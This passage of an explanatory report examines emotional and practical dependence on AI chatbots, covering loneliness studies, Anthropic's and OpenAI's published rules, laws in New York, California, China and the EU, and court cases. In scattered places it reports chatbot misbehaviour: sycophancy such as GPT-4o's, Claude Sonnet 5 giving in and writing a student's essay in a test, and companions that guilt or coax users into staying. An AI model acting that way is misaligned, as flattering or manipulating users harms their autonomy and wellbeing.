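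A time limit would harm an isolated man more than one who lives with others. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) argues that there is no clear point at which the amount of emotional support from AI becomes too much. It looks instead for use that has become compulsive, excludes other people or reduces the user's autonomy. Sharma and colleagues similarly instructed Claude, as a grader, to distinguish someone who relies on AI alone from someone who consults it regularly but also sees friends and copes when it is unavailable. By these standards, Frank's nightly chats are no reason to restrict him if he still goes out and can miss an evening without distress.

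### Would restricting companions make people lonelier?

A therapist interviewed for TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’* defended the comfort a chatbot can give. De Freitas and colleagues found that companion chatbots reduced loneliness over the course of a week. If so, taking them away might leave people lonelier.

Zhao and colleagues found the opposite for general assistants. Among their 625 participants, those who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who gave it up for a day, by about 0.1 standard deviations. They also saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to AI. Working time did not change noticeably, but the researchers did not report how much work people got done.

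This is good evidence that even practical uses of AI can replace human contact, but weak evidence about Frank. About 84 per cent of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2 per cent of conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. Everyone had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which someone who depended on an AI companion might have refused. They also knew they would get it back.

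The group that gave up AI for two weeks was still less lonely two weeks after the block ended, but this result is less certain. About 76 per cent of that group and 66 per cent of the comparison group answered the later survey, so the people who remained in the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

Whether a restriction makes someone lonelier probably depends on what they do instead. An office worker who can't ask ChatGPT about a spreadsheet may ask a colleague. If Frank's AI companion shuts down at nine each evening, he may ring his sister or sit alone until he goes to bed. His provider can't tell from his chat records which he does, so it should offer him a limit that he can set and remove himself.

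## What do developers' own rules and the law require?

For now, Frank's provider mostly decides whether he can set his own time limit. Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules on how their chatbots should treat people who rely on them, and governments in the United States, China and Europe have begun to regulate companion chatbots. Anthropic's rules cover more kinds of reliance than any of these laws, but Anthropic can change its rules at any time.

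### Reliance a person would endorse

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude and is used in its training. The company does not want Claude to encourage reliance that is against a person's genuine interest. It accepts reliance that the person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. When a person turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too.

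By this test, Deborah can have all her code written for her. That fits the view that any duty to teach a competent adult ends when she declines to be taught. The test works less well when a person's reliance on Claude has shaped what they prefer, for instance if a man has come to believe he can't write because Claude has written his letters for two years.

Claude also has to guess what a person would think on reflection, often from a single request. Anthropic leaves this to Claude's judgement because it thinks fixed rules fail in cases nobody foresaw. It worries, for example, that a model trained always to recommend professional help might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. It accepts that judgement is harder to predict and evaluate. For most kinds of reliance this seems right, since a rule that Claude must always teach would annoy Deborah and be useless to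 Irene. But making someone feel guilty for saying goodbye is wrong in nearly every case. Users would lose almost nothing under a flat rule against it, and outsiders could easily test whether Claude followed it.

The constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models but not to some specialised ones. Companies that build apps on Claude can give it a persona and change many of its defaults, within Anthropic's usage policies. How a companion app built on Claude treats a lonely user therefore depends partly on the company behind the app.

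### OpenAI's hard rules and defaults

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that some of the Spec's rules hold whatever users or developers want, while others are defaults that apply until someone asks for something else. A pupil can ask for either hints or the answer.

In October 2025, OpenAI made it explicit in the Spec that its models should support and respect users' relationships with other people. Users and developers cannot override this rule. According to Search Engine Journal, the company defines emotional reliance as signs of an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. Frank would meet that definition if he stopped seeing his sister because he preferred the chatbot. A woman who is afraid to send an email until ChatGPT has checked it probably would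 not, because she isn't attached to ChatGPT.

OpenAI also promises to optimise the model's replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This leaves the company to decide which of Frank's evenings with the model were beneficial.

### Can outsiders check?

Anyone can read these documents and test what the chatbots write. In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of test scenarios that cover as much of the Spec as possible, along with a chart of its models' scores. It admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, partly because it tends to write the Spec up to three months ahead of the models. Anthropic promises to report gaps between Claude's behaviour and the constitution, for example in the system cards for its models. It has also published test results on sycophancy and on how Claude handles conversations about self-harm, but neither test can show whether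 people are losing the ability to manage without Claude.

Rules are easier to check than judgements. In the ImpactBench test, Claude Sonnet 5 gave in to a simulated student with a deadline and wrote the whole essay. Whether that broke Anthropic's rules depends on whether such a student would endorse it on reflection, and an outside tester can't ask because the student is simulated.

Companies' own figures can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI reported that its October 2025 update reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 per cent. An 80 per cent reduction could mean a fall from 50 per cent of replies to 10, or from 5 per cent to 1. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests. This should prevent a repeat of the testing gap that allowed the release of the sycophantic GPT-4o, but testing replies cannot confirm what the company optimises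 for.

### Reminders in New York and California

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and protects adults as well as children. An operator must tell users that they are not talking to a human, and repeat this at least every three hours if the conversation continues. It must also have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

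California's SB 243, as enacted in 2025, requires chatbot operators to have a procedure for handling users' suicidal thoughts, and to tell users that the chatbot is not human wherever a reasonable person might think it is. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

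An early version of the Californian bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed this requirement, the part of the bill that dealt most directly with design for dependence, before the bill passed.

The remaining reminders will do little for someone like Frank, who chats for an hour and never reaches the three-hour mark. He also knows that his companion is software, so his dependence doesn't come from a misunderstanding. Sofi (2026), in *What China's Emotional AI Rules Get Right About Chatbot Design*, complains that American efforts mostly treat chatbot harms as a problem of disclosure and access, not of how the chatbot interacts with people. This fairly describes both laws, apart from their rules on suicide. Other states are following, mainly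 to protect children. Legal 500's *Smiling Faces And Safer Online Spaces* (2026) lists New Jersey among those that have recently passed laws on chatbots and companions.

### China's rules on human-like chatbots

China's rules on human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. The details below come from a draft that the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, published in December 2025, so the final rules may differ.

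The draft covered services that simulate a personality and engage people emotionally, whatever the user's age. It required providers to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to bring in a human when someone mentioned suicide. Providers also had to get separate consent before training a model on emotional conversations and give notice before withdrawing a feature. It prohibited them from making dependence a design goal or obstructing people who wanted to leave.

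New York and California already required reminders every three hours, so Sofi gives the draft too much credit by suggesting that no American proposal had attempted mandatory interruptions of this kind. The draft's rules on design goals and on leaving were more distinctive. They come close to two of the duties Frank's provider owes him: to avoid creating needless dependence and to keep him free to leave.

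The draft also required providers to watch for signs that users were becoming too dependent. This gives companies power over lonely users, which would be worrying in any country. It is worse under a government that can readily obtain companies' data and that, in the same draft, tied what chatbots may say to "socialist core values".

### What the EU KIDS Act would do

The European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. It was still a proposal in late November, and the Commission was taking comments until 3 December, according to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană amână cu 12 luni unele proiecte de legi naționale* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, can both change it. If they adopt it, most of the rules would apply about six months after it enters into force, according to Sheppard's *The EU Proposes Children’s Online Safety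 Rules In EU KIDS Act* (2026).

Article 14 would cover AI companions and general chatbots that people under 18 can use. Zarkos (2026), in *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act*, goes through its main requirements. Providers would have to:

- avoid simulating personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", and follow the proposal's wider rules against addictive design
- leave information from a minor's earlier conversations out of later ones by default, with some exceptions
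- let guardians control access for children under 13
- test for risks to minors' health, safety, rights, well-being and development before launch, and monitor for harm afterwards

Under the proposal, social networks and games could not switch on a built-in chatbot automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it, and they would have to let minors opt out easily. The Commission recommended much of this in non-binding guidelines in 2025. The proposal would allow fines of up to 6 per cent of a chatbot provider's worldwide annual turnover, according to National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act*.

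Galissaire (2026) points out in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* that the proposal sets a minimum age for social media accounts but takes a different approach to chatbots. In a YouGov survey, 14 per cent of French 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI said they confided in it. A ban would take the chatbot away from all of them, including any who had nobody else to confide in. Regulating chatbot design instead makes sense if regulators can tell which designs cause dependence.

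### When is a child emotionally dependent?

Dependency is hard to curb because it can develop through messages that each look harmless. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, imagines an AI companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells her it missed her, and promises always to be there. Over several months, she may come to rely on the companion instead of on other people. The same messages might affect a ten-year-old differently from a seventeen-year-old.

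Article 14 does not forbid a warm tone or a feeling of closeness, so a regulator would need to distinguish ordinary attachment from dependence. Signs such as distress when the chatbot is unavailable appear only after the harm has happened, but the rule is supposed to apply before launch, to features "likely" to cause dependence.

Zarkos describes an experiment by Kim, Xie and Yang with 284 pairs of adolescents and parents, who compared written chatbot replies. The adolescents felt closer to a chatbot that wrote like a friend than to one that was more open about being a machine, and they trusted the friendly one more. Those who preferred the friendlier style tended to have worse family relationships and more stress and anxiety. The experiment doesn't show that anybody became dependent, but it does show that a provider can measure the immediate effect of a writing style.

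A direct test before launch would have to be enormous. Suppose, with invented figures, that over six months a clingy design makes 2 children in 1,000 severely dependent and a plain one makes 1 in 1,000. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the number of children needed in each group is about:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

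With $p_1 = 0.002$ and $p_2 = 0.001$, that comes to roughly 23,500 children per group, or 47,000 in all. Half would spend six months using a product that the company suspected of harming children.

Regulators will probably have to settle for testing behaviour that plausibly leads to dependence. They could say goodbye to a chatbot two hundred times, as De Freitas and colleagues did, and count how often it tries to prolong the conversation. They could also check whether it claims to have missed a child or discourages her from telling a friend. Companies might learn to remove the phrases being tested for and find other ways to bring children back, so monitoring after launch would still matter. The proposal exempts micro and small companies from that monitoring, although a small companion app may be more dangerous than a large general chatbot.

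Article 14 does not expressly mention training, which can make a chatbot agreeable and human-like without anyone adding a feature. Roeingh worries about this gap, but it may be smaller than he fears because the article covers "system behaviours" as well as design features. A provider whose training produced a clingy chatbot would still have to correct it.

### Should a chatbot remember a child?

A companion chatbot that remembers a child's favourite song and last week's quarrel can seem to know her. The Commission wants to limit this memory because it lets a chatbot collect sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. But if a child says one night that she wants to die, a chatbot with no record of it the next morning may miss the danger. Roeingh reports that the proposal therefore allows chatbots to reuse earlier conversations where safety requires it. To use this exception, a provider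 would have to store some of what the child said and decide which parts concern her safety. Without outside checks, the provider could then use the stored conversations for other purposes.

Memory also helps with teaching. A chatbot tutor needs a record of which fractions a student got wrong on Tuesday to judge how much help to withdraw on Thursday. Zarkos reads the rule as a default setting, not a ban, so it may allow such memory. But a rule meant to reduce emotional dependence could still make it harder to build a chatbot that teaches well.

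The rule might not apply to Callum's school tutor at all, because the proposal exempts mainly educational services run by or for a school or similar organisation. The exemption would let the tutor remember his mistakes. It would also remove the duty to test the tutor for risks to his development, although a maths tutor that gives away answers could hold him back.

### What the courts have decided

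The best-known American case concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who became intensely attached to a Character.AI chatbot and died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of his mother's lawsuit go ahead and treated the app as a product for her claims about its design. Character.AI and Google settled her case and several others on undisclosed terms in January 2026, before the court decided whether design that encourages dependence is a defect, as Gordon-Tapiero thinks it can be. Other companies still have a reason for caution, because the early ruling shows that such a claim can survive a motion to dismiss.

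In April 2025, Italy's data-protection authority issued a decision against Replika's provider over transparency, its legal basis for using people's data, and weak age checks. So regulators can act against companion apps without a law on dependence, but only on other grounds.

The First Amendment also limits how far American lawmakers can dictate what people and companies say. Sofi notes that a rule requiring break reminders depends only on elapsed time, whereas a rule about how a chatbot must respond to distress depends on the content of the conversation and is easier to challenge. A law that made chatbots give hints instead of answers would probably face the same objection.

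### How the rules compare with the five duties

| Duty | Companies' own rules | Laws and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Not to create needless dependence | Anthropic: no reliance against a person's interest. OpenAI: no encouraging emotional reliance | EU proposal, for minors; China's draft, for everyone |
| To disclose dependence as it forms | Mostly left to the model's judgement | Mainly notices that the chatbot is an AI, and break reminders |
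| To keep exit open | Anthropic: no manipulation or compulsive use | China's draft; EU proposal, for chatbots inside other services |
| To help with independence on request | Anthropic: take account of a wish to improve. OpenAI: follow the user's instructions | No specific duty |
| To build capacity unasked | Left to judgement | No specific duty |

Most of the legal provisions forbid something or require a notice. The notices cover facts about the chatbot, such as that it isn't human, but not what is happening to the user. New York requires operators to tell Frank every three hours that he is talking to a machine, but it doesn't require them to show him that the hours he spends talking to it have doubled since spring.

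None of these laws requires a provider to build anyone's abilities. The proposed duty to test for risks to minors' development comes closest. A regulator could argue that a chatbot that does all of a child's homework harms her development, and that giving hints instead is an appropriate safeguard. Even then, the provider would only have to avoid making her worse off. The lack of a duty to teach is a gap in the law for children, though not for adults.

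Adults get less protection from emotional dependence too. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative practices, and the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age, but only where they distort people's behaviour and meet a further test of harm. A chatbot's plea for Frank to stay another minute probably would not be banned. The EU's data-protection law lets people move the data they have given one service to another. This should cover what Frank typed but may not cover the chatbot's replies, which he would also miss. Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre, considers existing EU rules on AI companions insufficient and makes three proposals for the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law that could protect adults.

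These laws mostly concern companionship, suicide and deception, and they barely cover skill loss. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which do not yet apply, are a partial exception. A hospital that uses such a system will have to assign people with the necessary competence and training to oversee it. A doctor who can no longer find adenomas without the software arguably lacks that competence, so the hospital might have to make her practise unaided. That duty would fall on the hospital, not on the company that sold the software.
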